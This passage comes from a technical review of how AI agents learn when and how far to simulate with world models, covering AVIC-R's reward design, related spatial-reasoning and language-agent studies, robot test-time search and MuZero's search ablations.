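where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The group's own mean serves as REINFORCE's reference level $b$, so the method needs no second network to estimate how hard each question is. Two further terms limit how far the policy can move in one update and how far it can drift from the original model.

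The reward is

$$r = \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}} - 0.1\,n - 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong skip}} - 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{unreadable}} .$$

Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of movements in the plan. A correct skip earns 1, and a correct call with three movements earns 0.7. A wrong call with three movements earns −0.3, but a wrong skip earns −0.5.

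Suppose a group has only four attempts. Two skip the world model and answer wrongly, and two call it with three movements each, one answering correctly and the other wrongly. The mean reward is −0.15. The correct call gets an $A_i$ of about 1.7, the wrong call −0.3 and each wrong skip −0.7. Training therefore discourages the wrong call less than the wrong skips, although all three ended in the same wrong answer.

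If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the question provides no learning signal. This is common on easy questions, where every attempt can succeed without calling the world model. Yu and colleagues therefore chose roughly 3,000 training questions, about 70% of which GPT-4o had answered wrongly without imagination.

AVIC-R trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, as its policy model, adjusting only 5 million of its roughly 8 billion parameters. The world model (Stable Virtual Camera) and the answering model stay fixed. Training ran for up to 300 updates, each with 8 questions and 16 attempts per question, so it needed at most 38,400 calls to the world model. Once trained, AVIC-R makes about nine fewer calls per question than the always-on search, so it would offset the training calls after about 4,100 questions.

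### When a call pays

The reward implies a break-even point. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer without imagination, and $q$ the chance after a call with $n$ movements. The expected rewards are

$$\text{skip: } p - 0.5(1-p) = 1.5p - 0.5, \qquad \text{call: } q - 0.1n,$$

so a call pays when

$$q > 1.5p - 0.5 + 0.1n .$$

For a plan of three movements, this gives:

| Accuracy without imagination, p | Accuracy a call must exceed |
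|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.15 (impossible) |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 |

When the model is likely to be right anyway, a call must improve accuracy a lot to earn more reward than skipping. At $p$ = 0.4, any improvement is enough. At $p$ = 0.2, a call earns more even if it lowers accuracy from 20% to 11%. A call that lowers accuracy can earn more than skipping whenever $p$ is below $1 - 0.2n$. For a single movement this limit is 0.8, so a call that lowers accuracy from 60% to 51% still earns more.

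Yu and colleagues added the wrong-skip penalty to keep the policy from ceasing to use imagination. Without it, a call increases expected reward only if $q$ exceeds $p + 0.1n$. The reward is 0 for a wrong skip and −0.3 for a wrong call with three movements, so an unsure policy does better by skipping. The metacontroller had the same risk early in training, and its entropy bonus countered it. The wrong-skip penalty is more targeted because it applies only when the agent skips and gets the answer wrong.

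They tested four sizes of the penalty, with GPT-4o as the answering model:

| Wrong-skip penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.7% |
| 0.3 | 74.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.3% |
| 1.0 | 67.2% |

Without the penalty, the trained agent scored well below the 71.3% that the same policy model reaches with prompts alone. The largest penalty, 1.0, also hurt performance. It lowers the break-even for a three-movement call at $p$ = 0.6 from 0.70 to 0.50, so the reward favours many calls that make the answer worse.

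A wrong skip is worse than a wrong call only for plans with up to four movements. With five movements the two are equal, and with six the wrong call is worse, earning −0.6. The paper's description of a wrong skip as strictly worse than the most heavily penalized wrong call is therefore inaccurate for these longer plans.

Like the penalty, the mix of training questions favors calling the world model. About 30% of answers on the training mix are right without imagination. For a policy that can't tell easy questions from hard ones, a three-movement call therefore raises the expected reward if it leads to a correct answer more than 25% of the time. Under the same reward, that threshold would be 70% on the test questions, where GPT-4o is right about 60% of the time. Part of what the policy learned may therefore be a general tendency to call the world model.

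### Accuracy and calls on SAT-Real

The trained gate calls the world model on 92% of questions, but it saves computation by requesting far less each time than the always-on search. The table compares the versions across four answering models. The prompted version uses the same model to decide and to answer, while the trained version always uses the small Qwen model to decide.

| Answering model | No world model | Always on, 12.34 calls | Prompted AVIC | AVIC-R, 3.03 calls |
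|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 59.3% | 66.7% | 68.0% | **69.3%** |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 69.3% | 69.3% | **77.3%** |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.0% | 77.3% | 79.3% | **80.0%** |
| o1 | 74.6% | 77.3% | **85.3%** | 80.0% |

The prompted version averaged 0.64 calls per question with InternVL3-14B, 0.73 with GPT-4.1 and 1.28 with o1. It matched or beat the always-on search with at most about a tenth of the calls, and this saving is the firmest result in the table.

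The differences in accuracy are less certain. One question is worth 0.67 percentage points, and the standard error of a score near 70% is almost 4 points. With InternVL3-14B, always-on search answered 100 questions correctly, the prompted version 102 and AVIC-R 104. AVIC-R has a large advantage, 12 questions, only with GPT-4o, the answering model it trained with. With o1, the prompted version answered eight more questions correctly than AVIC-R and made less than half as many calls.

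With prompts alone, the small policy model scored 61.3% when InternVL3-14B answered and 72.6% when GPT-4.1 answered, both below the always-on search. Training raised these scores by 8.0 and 7.4 points. It also raised the number of calls from 1.81 to 3.03, so the model improved partly by simulating more.

Yu and colleagues write that AVIC-R uses the fewest imagined views per question, 3.60 compared with 4.55 for the prompted GPT-4o. These averages appear to cover only the questions on which the gate called the world model. The prompted GPT-4o called it on half of the questions, so over all questions it averaged about 2.3 views, while AVIC-R averaged 3.3.

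Deciding whether and what to imagine also takes time. With GPT-4.1, a direct answer took 3.9 seconds, prompted AVIC took 29.0 and the always-on search took 177.8. Of AVIC's 29 seconds, the policy model spent 14.9 on these decisions and the world model spent 9.6 rendering views. The reward does not penalize decision time. Each world-model call took about 13 seconds in both systems, which suggests that the number of calls determines rendering time, but the reward penalizes movements instead.

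The always-on search also represents fixed budgets poorly. Yang and colleagues found that with GPT-4o, its accuracy on SAT-Real peaked after two rounds and fell slightly in the third, because the rendered views got worse further from the original image. Yu and colleagues tested fixed numbers of views, apparently with GPT-4.1, since the score without any was 74.0%. One view raised the score to about 76% and two raised it to about 80%, but adding more brought no further gain. A fixed budget of two views, chosen after seeing the results, matched AVIC-R's 80.0%. This leaves little evidence that adapting the amount of imagination to each question improves accuracy.

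A better world model can matter as much as a better gate. When Yang and colleagues tested the always-on search with a world model they had trained for these camera movements, it reached 82.6% with GPT-4.1 and 84.7% with o1. (Their score for GPT-4.1 without a world model was 67.3%, lower than in the table above, so the two sets of tests are not fully comparable.) When Yu and colleagues replaced Stable Virtual Camera with Cosmos, which has less stable camera paths, the prompted version with o1 fell from 85.3% to 77.3% and AVIC-R fell from 80.0% to 76.0%.

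### What the gate, the plans and the verifier contribute

Yu and colleagues tested the parts by adding them one at a time, with Qwen as the policy model and GPT-4o as the answering model. With the gate alone, the agent runs a MindJourney-style search whenever it decides to call the world model. Without the verifier, it answers once for each plan and takes a majority vote.

| Parts in use | Prompted | Calls | Trained | Calls |
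|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 68.0% | 7.40 | 72.6% | 7.94 |
| Gate and plans | 69.3% | 2.21 | 75.3% | 3.37 |
| Gate, plans and verifier | 71.3% | 1.81 | 77.3% | 3.03 |

The always-on search scored 69.3% in this setting. The trained gate alone answered about five more questions correctly, and the plans and the verifier added another seven. The plans also saved most of the calls. The comparison lacks an agent that always calls the world model but keeps the trained plans and the verifier. The gate skips the call on only 12 of the 150 questions, so such an agent would behave the same way on the other 138.

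Sampling several plans seems to improve accuracy considerably. With GPT-4.1, an agent that followed a single sample averaged 0.51 world-model calls per question and scored 73.3%, slightly worse than with no world model. With five samples, it averaged 0.73 calls and scored 79.3%.

A separate experiment with GPT-4o compared ways to choose among five rendered plans. Accuracy was 70.0% with a random choice, 75.3% with a vote on the answers and 77.3% with the verifier. At least one of the five plans led to the right answer in 88.0% of cases, so the verifier missed a good plan in 10.7% of cases. *Probing the effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-time Scaling* (Jha, 2025) reports a similar limit for verifiers in MindJourney's search. A verifier that checks specific claims about each view improved results on SAT-Real. On MMSI-Bench, a harder benchmark with several images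 per question, more imagination did not bring consistent gains with any verifier.

Yu and colleagues tested how much AVIC-R could gain from better decisions. When they used the correct answers to decide whether to call the world model or skip it, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.0%. When they also used the answers to pick the best of the sampled plans, accuracy reached 95.3%. The first change corrected 16 answers. The trained gate had skipped the world model on only 12 questions, so on at least four of the 16 it called the model when it should have skipped it.

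Hindsight inflates these gains too: on a question with two options, five independent random guesses include the right one 97% of the time.

Yu and colleagues also report that 50.5% of AVIC-R's calls improve the final answer, a measure they call "precision". This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Without imagination, GPT-4o is wrong on about 40% of questions, and the gate calls the world model on 92%, so at most 43% of the questions with a call could change from wrong to right.

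### Which questions benefit

Yu and colleagues sorted the model's errors on SAT-Real by hand. The largest group, 42%, required switching to another point of view, and 32% depended on how the scene would look after an action. Imagination corrected 57.1% of the errors about actions but only 28.5% of those about the motion of objects or the camera. The percentages are consistent with a total of 66 errors, which would mean imagination corrected 12 of 21 and 2 of 7. The direction of the difference is plausible, but the groups are small.

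The trained gate partly followed this pattern. It called the world model on every question about the consequences of an action and on 79% of those about another perspective. The prompted GPT-4o was more erratic, calling it on every question about camera movement and on none about object movement. Across all categories, GPT-4o called the world model on only 44% of the questions that needed it.

GPT-4o also answered about 500 computer-generated questions of the same kinds, and the methods ranked in the same order as on the photographs. It scored 61.0% without a world model, 72.3% with the always-on search, 73.8% with prompted AVIC and 77.1% with AVIC-R. Prompted AVIC also raised GPT-4.1's score on MMSI-Bench from 30.9% to 33.8%.

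The navigation test used Room-to-Room, in which an agent follows written directions through scanned buildings. Yu and colleagues added prompted AVIC to MapGPT, which uses GPT-4o to choose where to go next. At each step, the policy model decides whether to render extra views by moving a virtual camera while the agent stays in place. The share of routes that ended near the target rose from 36.0% to 37.5%, and the share that passed near it at any point rose from 41.6% to 45.3%. Yu and colleagues compared this agent with one that never imagines but not with one that always does, so the result is stronger evidence for using imagination than for choosing when to use it.

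### Rewarding the gain from imagination

AVIC-R's reward does not depend on whether calling the world model changed the answer. *Thinking with Imagination* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Astra, an agent that learns when to call a world model from a reward that includes this effect. During training, the system also answers each question without the world model. The reward for an attempt rises by 0.1 if imagination turned a wrong answer into a right one, and falls by 0.03 if it did the reverse. An earlier phase of training adds 0.02 for any use of the world model, so that the agent first learns how to use it.

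| Training | Attempts with a call | Accuracy on MMSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the gain only | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| Bonus for use only | 98.1% | 36.1% |
| First phase only | 98.0% | 36.8% |
| Both phases | 61.5% | **38.8%** |

Rewarding only the gain led to the collapse that the wrong-skip penalty is meant to prevent, because useful calls were too rare early in training. After both phases, Astra skipped the world model more than a third of the time, although its reward doesn't penalize computation. Skipping could still help because unneeded views can make the answer worse.

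Zhu and colleagues also ran a comparison that is missing for AVIC-R, in which they changed only whether a trained agent could choose to use the world model. On questions about positions, the agent scored 36.4% when it had to answer directly, 40.1% when it had to use the world model and 42.3% when it could choose. Forced imagination helped with questions about the camera but lowered accuracy on questions about the relation between two objects from 28.7% to 24.3%. This is more direct evidence for a learned gate than the comparison between AVIC-R and the always-on search, because those two systems also differ in their plans, verifier and number of calls.

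*WorldMind* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rewards each call separately. After each simulated view, the agent receives the increase in its estimated chance of a correct answer, scaled down if the camera movement or the result is unreliable, minus a fixed penalty for the call. This is close to the older definition of a computation's value as the improvement it brings minus a penalty for performing it. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, training with this reward reached 70.2%, compared with 68.1% when only the final answer was rewarded. WorldMind also scored higher than AVIC on all three benchmarks in the study, by 59.2% to 38.6% on one, but it trains the model that answers the questions, whereas AVIC leaves that model unchanged.

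## Language-model and robot agents that choose how far to look ahead

AVIC-R decides once per question whether to imagine. An agent with a long task can decide again before every action and choose how many steps to simulate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that work in text, treats this depth as the key design choice, because looking only a few steps ahead misses later consequences and searching deeply takes far more computation. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that sets the depth itself.

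### Setting the horizon before each action

The agent reads and writes text. In ALFWorld, the benchmark Liu, Wang and colleagues use most, it does household tasks such as heating an object in a microwave and putting it in a given place. Its world model is a second language model, trained to predict the next observation from the current one and an action. Before each real action, the agent does the following:

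1. It reads the current state and chooses a horizon $K$, from zero up to a maximum of 3 to 8 steps, depending on the benchmark.
2. It proposes an action, the world model predicts the result, and the two take turns until the rollout has $K$ steps.
3. It reads the rollout and chooses a real action, which may differ from the first imagined one.

The agent acts immediately when $K$ = 0, so the choice of $K$ determines both whether to simulate and how far. The agent imagines one chain and cannot branch.

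Liu, Wang and colleagues made two versions. In the prompted version, an ordinary language model is told to state how many steps it needs, and later to reflect on the rollout. The model is not trained for the task and is not penalized for imagined steps.

The trained version has a small extra layer that outputs a probability for each horizon. Expert demonstrations show which action to take but not how far to look ahead, so Liu, Wang and colleagues computed a horizon for every expert step:

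$$\tilde K = \arg\max_k\,\big[\log p(a^* \mid s, \hat\tau^{(k)}) - \lambda k\big].$$

Here $a^*$ is the expert's action in state $s$, $\hat\tau^{(k)}$ is a rollout of $k$ steps, $p$ is the probability the agent gives to the expert's action after reading the rollout, and $\lambda$ is a penalty of 0.2 per imagined step. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

| Imagined steps | Probability of the expert's action | Score |
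|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.89 |
| 2 | 0.65 | **−0.83** |
| 3 | 0.70 | −0.96 |

The label is two steps. If the agent gives the expert's action a probability above 0.82, the label is always zero, because even raising that probability to 1 would increase its logarithm by less than 0.2.

One weakness of the labels is that they come from rollouts that follow the expert's own actions. By the paper's definition, each rollout starts with the action that the agent then has to guess, so it can score well because the agent copies that action, even if the predicted consequences are useless. When the agent works alone, the rollout contains the agent's own proposed action instead.

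After learning from these labels, the agent trains with reinforcement learning in the benchmark. Its reward at each step is the task reward minus 0.2 for each imagined step and 0.01 for the real step. An entropy bonus keeps its choice of horizon varied. The bonus has a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of the weight used for the metacontroller.

If a success is worth 1, as the paper's definitions suggest, the penalty is so high that five imagined steps in an episode would cancel a success. The trained agent used 21% of the extra tokens it would use if it always imagined five steps. If token use grows in proportion to the horizon, that is about one imagined step per action, or about eight in a typical ALFWorld task, for a total penalty of about 1.6. An agent that never imagined and failed every task would receive a higher reward. Either the real reward has a different scale, or training stopped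 long before the agent had adapted to the penalty.

### Gains over fixed horizons

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when the agent is Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. For StableToolBench, a test of calling software tools, it shows a pass rate that gives half credit to uncertain cases.

| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld (new variations) | WebShop | StableToolBench |
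|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no world model | 19.3 | 8.6 | 18.6 | 26 |
| Prompted, chooses its horizon | 41.4 | 19.9 | 25.3 | 35 |
| Trained to imitate experts | 70.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 42 |
| Best other trained method | 82.1 | 54.3 | 61.2 | 44 |
| Trained, chooses its horizon | **88.6** | **57.0** | **68.1** | **68** |

The prompted agent solved 58 of the 140 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 27 for the agent without a world model. Of the 31 extra successes, 27 came from tasks that only require finding one or two objects and putting them somewhere. On the 81 tasks that also involve cleaning, heating, cooling or examining an object, the prompted agent solved 16 and the other agent solved 12. Foresight from prompting therefore helped least on tasks where one action has to prepare for a later one.

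Some of the gain could come from extra computation. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this with agents that use a similar amount of computation to propose several actions and pick one, without predicting any results. These agents solved 36.4% of ALFWorld tasks with prompting and 78.1% with training. Predicting results therefore seems to help beyond the extra computation, though with prompting the agents that do it solved only seven more tasks.

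The trained agent's improvement is harder to attribute. Without the reinforcement stage, its ALFWorld score fell from 88.6% to 71.4%, which is only one more task than plain imitation solved. Its ScienceWorld score fell from 59.7% to 46.0%, below the 53.6% that plain imitation averages over the same test sets. The supervised training on horizons therefore added little or nothing. The gain came from reinforcement, which trained the choice of actions as well as the choice of horizon. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not include an agent with the same reinforcement training but no world model, which would separate the two effects.

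The paper compares the adaptive agent with agents that always imagine the same number of steps. With a fixed horizon, success on ALFWorld peaked at three steps and then declined, because the world model's predictions got less accurate with each step. The adaptive agent solved more tasks with fewer tokens than the fixed-horizon agents. This comparison is the most important result for metacontrol, but the paper presents it as a plot and does not state whether each fixed-horizon agent had its own reinforcement training.

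The adaptive agents also did better, with fewer tokens, than agents whose horizons were drawn at random before each action. But the random-horizon agent compared with the trained agent had been trained only by imitation, so this comparison also doesn't separate the effect of choosing the horizon from the effect of reinforcement training. Jensen and colleagues' shuffled-timing test was better controlled because it used the same trained agent and the same number of rollouts.

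The agent also looked further ahead on benchmarks with longer tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues interpreted this as adaptation to complexity, but they had set a higher maximum lookahead for those benchmarks.

The world model's accuracy mattered more than its size. The prompted agent did worse with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model not trained on ALFWorld, than with the small models trained on it. The gap was much smaller when the agent had been trained to use the world model's predictions, which resembles the earlier result for I2A.

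### Offering a simulator to agents that never trained with one

The prompted agent always has to name a horizon. Many language-model agents instead receive a list of tools and decide whether to use any. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a simulator as such a tool. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, navigating a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

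The table shows success rates for six of the models without the simulator, with the option to use it, and with an instruction to use it before every action. The last column covers the optional setting.

| Model | None | Optional | Required | Episodes with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |
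| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |

Optional access to simulation lowered the average for six of the nine models, and required use lowered it for all nine. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents are bad at deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. Some agents went round in loops, replanned without moving, or simulated only the action they already favoured.

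Part of the loss occurs simply because simulated turns count towards each episode's 15-turn limit. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate in the navigation task, it used an average of 13.9 of its 14.7 turns on simulation, which left less than one turn for moving. Its success rate fell from 26% to 5%. Even with optional access, Llama-4-Maverick had about seven real turns per episode instead of almost ten. Performance in the required setting is therefore weak evidence of how well the agents understood what they saw.

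The turn limit also means that most simulations aren't worth the turns they use. Simulating a step takes as many turns as taking it and reveals the same thing, but the real step also makes progress. Simulating first is worthwhile mainly when a mistake can't be undone, as on the frozen lake and in Sokoban. GPT-5 improved most on those two tasks, from 77% to 89% on the lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. It gained only one point with the robot arm and got slightly worse at navigation. On the lake, where episodes are short, requiring simulation raised its score further, to 91%. This evidence is only suggestive, because each task had just 64 episodes and the other models don't show the same pattern.

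Episodes with more calls also failed more often. That doesn't show that the calls caused the failures, because an agent may simulate more when a task is hard, as the metacontroller did.

Qian and colleagues also tested questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never called the generator, but its accuracy changed by one point on each of the four question sets when the tool was available. This gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary for reasons unrelated to simulation.

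The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none had been trained to use the simulator. Training can change how an agent uses one. *WM-R1* (2026) describes an agent that operates computer screens and receives a lower reward if it uses its world model much more or much less than in its other attempts at the same task. Over training, its calls to the model fell from about 4 to 1.8 per task while its reward rose. By the end, it called the model mainly when it was unsure of an action's effect or when a mistake would spoil the rest of the task.

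### How often to write a plan

A language-model agent can also think ahead by writing a plan in words before it acts. The same network writes the plan and chooses the actions, and no separate world model predicts the next state and returns it to the agent. But the agent still has to decide when planning is worth the effort.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied when language-model agents should plan in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. They first told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model how often to plan, without training it, and later trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to choose for itself.

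| Agent | When it plans | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, untrained | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, untrained | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, trained | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, trained | When it chooses | **0.387** | 1,714 |

Planning at every step was hardly better than never planning, although it used about 70 times as many tokens. In a second task, finding a route through a partly hidden network, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that constant replanning makes an agent keep changing course. Too much planning can therefore harm an agent's performance even when computation is unlimited.

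The best frequency varied with the model and the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network task with no plan or with roughly one at the start.

The small model could not learn to plan by reinforcement learning alone. It scored 0.210 when it could choose to plan and 0.274 when it could not plan. It first had to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger model, which planned at fixed intervals of 2 to 12 steps. The small model could learn from those games how to write and follow a plan but not when one is needed, so any skill in timing must come from the reinforcement stage.

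The evidence that the agent learned when to plan is indirect. After reinforcement learning, it planned less often and wrote shorter plans, and a language-model judge found a good reason for 41% of its new plans, up from 35%. But Paglieri and colleagues did not train a small agent to plan at fixed intervals. The trained agents in the table differ in whether they plan at all, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much choosing when to plan helps.

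In early experiments, penalties for planning often made agents stop planning altogether, and Paglieri and colleagues left the penalties out of the main training. In a later test, penalties of 0.001 or 0.005 per token reduced planning but barely changed the score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent no longer needs to write down much of its reasoning. Similarly, Jensen and colleagues' maze agents needed fewer rollouts late in training.

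### More candidates and more careful simulation

Agents in office software or customer service may be unable to undo an action, and often cannot test it first in a copy of the whole system. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, use a language model as the world model that simulates actions, and let it look things up in the real system without changing anything. For each imagined action, the world model itself controls the computation by deciding what to look up next and when it has enough information, with a limit of six lookups.

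A simulator can need far fewer lookups if it chooses each one after seeing the result of the last. Suppose a prediction depends on a chain of three records, and each record reveals which of ten others to read next. A simulator that follows the chain needs at most four lookups. Li and colleagues prove that a simulator that must choose all its lookups in advance needs close to 1,000, the number of possible chains, to predict reliably.

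The agent imagines one or more complete attempts at a task, judges which is best, and carries that one out. Li and colleagues tested this with three language models on eight groups of tasks:

| Imagined attempts | Average success, simulator with lookups | Average success, simulator without lookups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 58.8% | 17.7% |
| 16 | 67.0% | 22.8% |

More simulation kept helping, but with diminishing returns. Each extra attempt added about 3.5 points between one and four attempts, and 0.7 points between four and sixteen. Accuracy mattered much more than quantity, since one attempt with lookups did far better than sixteen without them.

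Li and colleagues also had the simulator predict each result two or four times and combine the answers. With sixteen attempts, this further raised the success rate on all three benchmarks, bringing it closer to the rate the agent achieved by testing its attempts in the real environment. They did not determine which use of a given number of tokens is better. The number of attempts is fixed, so an easy task gets as many as a hard one.

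### When a robot's options all end the same way

Generating more candidates helps only if some are better than others. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this on simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. They tested Cosmos Policy, a robot controller that uses one network to generate actions, predicted camera images and an estimate of success.

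The controller generated eight short sequences of movements in each of 263 situations. Liu, Sun and colleagues ran the first 16 steps of each sequence from the same starting point, let the ordinary controller finish the task, and repeated the whole test once. This let them compare ways of choosing among the eight sequences.

Choosing the sequence with the highest estimate of success was 1.66 percentage points worse than choosing at random. Most of the loss came from one task, turning on a stove, but no task showed a benefit. Even a selector with hindsight gained only 1.40 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

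In 82% of the situations, all eight sequences led to the same outcome both times, even though the movements were no more similar than usual. This may be because the ordinary controller could repair a poor start or would fail even after a good one. Only 20 situations had one sequence that succeeded twice and another that failed twice, and chance alone would produce about 15. No manager could gain much here by choosing better or simulating longer. The result covers only one controller on one benchmark, with only a single choice per attempt.

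Liu, Sun and colleagues also found that the benchmark's graphics software sometimes sends the controller scrambled camera images after a reset, without reporting an error. This happened in 0.67% of episodes when the controller acted directly, but in up to 65% with a planning method that makes separate calls to predict and evaluate each future. A researcher comparing the two could therefore blame planning for failures caused by the scrambled images. The results on choosing among candidates come from data without this fault.

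Their audit also shows that counting arithmetic operations can overstate the time saved. Skipping part of the network's work removed 48% of its arithmetic but made the complete decision only 1.15 times as fast, because encoding and decoding images took more than half of the time.

World-model errors do correlate with failure in other robot tests. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a controller that predicts video along with its actions. In scenes with altered lighting, textures and table heights, it succeeded in 85% of attempts when its predictions were most accurate and in 27% when they were least accurate. The correlation was already visible in the first 100 steps, so the difficulty of predicting failed attempts doesn't fully explain it. But one network produces both the video and the movements, so an unfamiliar scene may disrupt both.

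*τ0-VLA* (2026) describes a robot controller that searches with its world model only when it is uncertain about what to do next. Labiosa and Hanna's results suggest that uncertainty is a sensible trigger, but the kitchen experiment shows that it is not sufficient. A robot can be unsure which of eight movements to make when all eight would work.

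## Whether agents need explicit planning at the moment of decision

A controller that decides how much an agent simulates is worth building only if simulating just before acting improves the action. Two lines of research give reason to doubt that it does. In experiments with MuZero, an agent that searches with a learned model, turning off search after training reduced performance only slightly on most tasks. Other researchers found that networks with no separate world model can form and revise plans.

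### What MuZero uses search for

MuZero compresses its observations into an internal state. Its model predicts the reward and the next internal state for any action. Another part of the network, the *prior*, takes an internal state and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the return. The model is trained only to predict rewards, returns and the results of search, so it doesn't have to predict what the game will look like.

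Before each move, MuZero runs a fixed number of simulations in a tree search like the one compared with I2A, except that the prior guides it. With the usual constants and up to a few hundred simulations, each one follows the actions with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + 1.25\,\pi(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $\pi(s,a)$ is the prior's probability for action $a$, and $Q$ and $N$ are the average values and visit counts from UCT, with $Q$ scaled to between 0 and 1. After 25 simulations, an untried action with a prior probability of 0.5 has a bonus of 3.1, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a bonus of 0.3. The search therefore spends most of its effort on moves that the prior already favours. The prior in turn learns to predict how often the search will visit each action, so it gradually absorbs the results.

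MuZero uses search for three purposes: to produce learning targets, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves in tests. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched these uses on and off separately. The table shows the results for agents that did not search during tests, on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is the full agent.

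| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| Cheetah (running) | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| Hero (Atari) | 92 | 109 | 100 |
| Ms. Pac-Man (Atari) | 46 | 58 | 93 |
| MiniPacman | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 49 | 35 | 56 |
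| Median | 69 | 67 | 90 |

An agent that computed its targets by looking only one step ahead, and never searched to choose a move, had a median of 47. Search during training therefore accounts for 43 points of the median, and search during testing adds only the last 10.

Two tasks benefited much more from test-time search than the median suggests. In Go, search raised the win rate against a strong amateur-level program from 40% to 72%, and in Acrobot it tripled the score. The average gain over the eight tasks is 19 points, twice the gain in the median. Search also helped in Sokoban more than the scale suggests, since it raised the share of levels solved from 85% to 97% and so removed about four fifths of the failures.

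### Deeper search, more search and better models

Hamrick and colleagues then limited the depth of the search during training and measured how well the prior played by itself afterwards. Depth made little difference on most tasks. Searching two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search still helped in Sokoban, Acrobot, Ms. Pac-Man and, most consistently, Go, but it made the MiniPacman agent worse.

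They also simplified how the search chooses its actions, using the formula above only for the first step or first few steps of each simulation and then sampling actions from the prior. This mattered only in Go. The result is a challenge to systems like the imagination-based planner, which learn where in a tree to simulate next. But it doesn't show that any choice of simulations will do, since sampling from a well-trained prior is already a sensible way to choose, whereas random imagined actions badly hurt Thinker's performance.

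More simulations during training generally improved performance, although too many lowered it on many tasks. After training, using up to 625 simulations per move helped slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban, hurt in MiniPacman and had no clear effect in the other tasks tested, which did not include Go. The median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 points lower than with the normal 10 to 50.

Errors in the model explain only part of this. Even with an exact simulator in place of the learned model, 25 or more simulations improved on the normal agent by a median of only about two points. The score more than doubled in Ms. Pac-Man, but there the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

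Another test shows why a perfect model isn't enough. Even with the exact simulator, performance collapsed when the agent used breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations try each action once, and the agent then picks the one with the highest estimated value. The agent played much worse this way than when it followed the prior without any search. The value estimates were unreliable for positions that follow bad moves, because they were trained on games in which the agent rarely made such moves. A manager that seeks out unlikely but informative actions to simulate could run into the same problem.

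### What is left for a manager to decide

These results suggest that on many standard tasks a good manager would learn to simulate rarely, and a designer could get nearly the same result by switching the search off. Hamrick and colleagues suggest switching it off where it adds little, to save computation. A manager could still be useful in Go and Acrobot, where search does help.

However, the experiments compare fixed search budgets using results averaged over whole games. If search changes the outcome of only one move in fifty, its average benefit will be small, but a manager that recognises that move could get that benefit with a fiftieth of the computation. The study did not measure how the benefit varies from move to move.

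In the spaceship experiments, by contrast, simulating before the burn cut the task loss to a fifth. One likely reason is that the metacontroller's controller never learned to imitate the outcome of its own planning, whereas MuZero's prior does so throughout training. MuZero was also tested on the same task it was trained on. When the researchers trained MiniPacman agents on a few mazes and tested them on new ones, search with the exact simulator helped more, especially when there were very few training mazes. The gain still levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

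*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* gives a theoretical reason to expect thinking to fade. In its model, a thinking step earns no reward and is discounted by $\gamma$ like any other step. An optimal policy therefore never thinks, because thinking for $k$ steps before acting would yield only $\gamma^k$ times the value of taking the same action immediately.

A policy that is still improving may choose to think if

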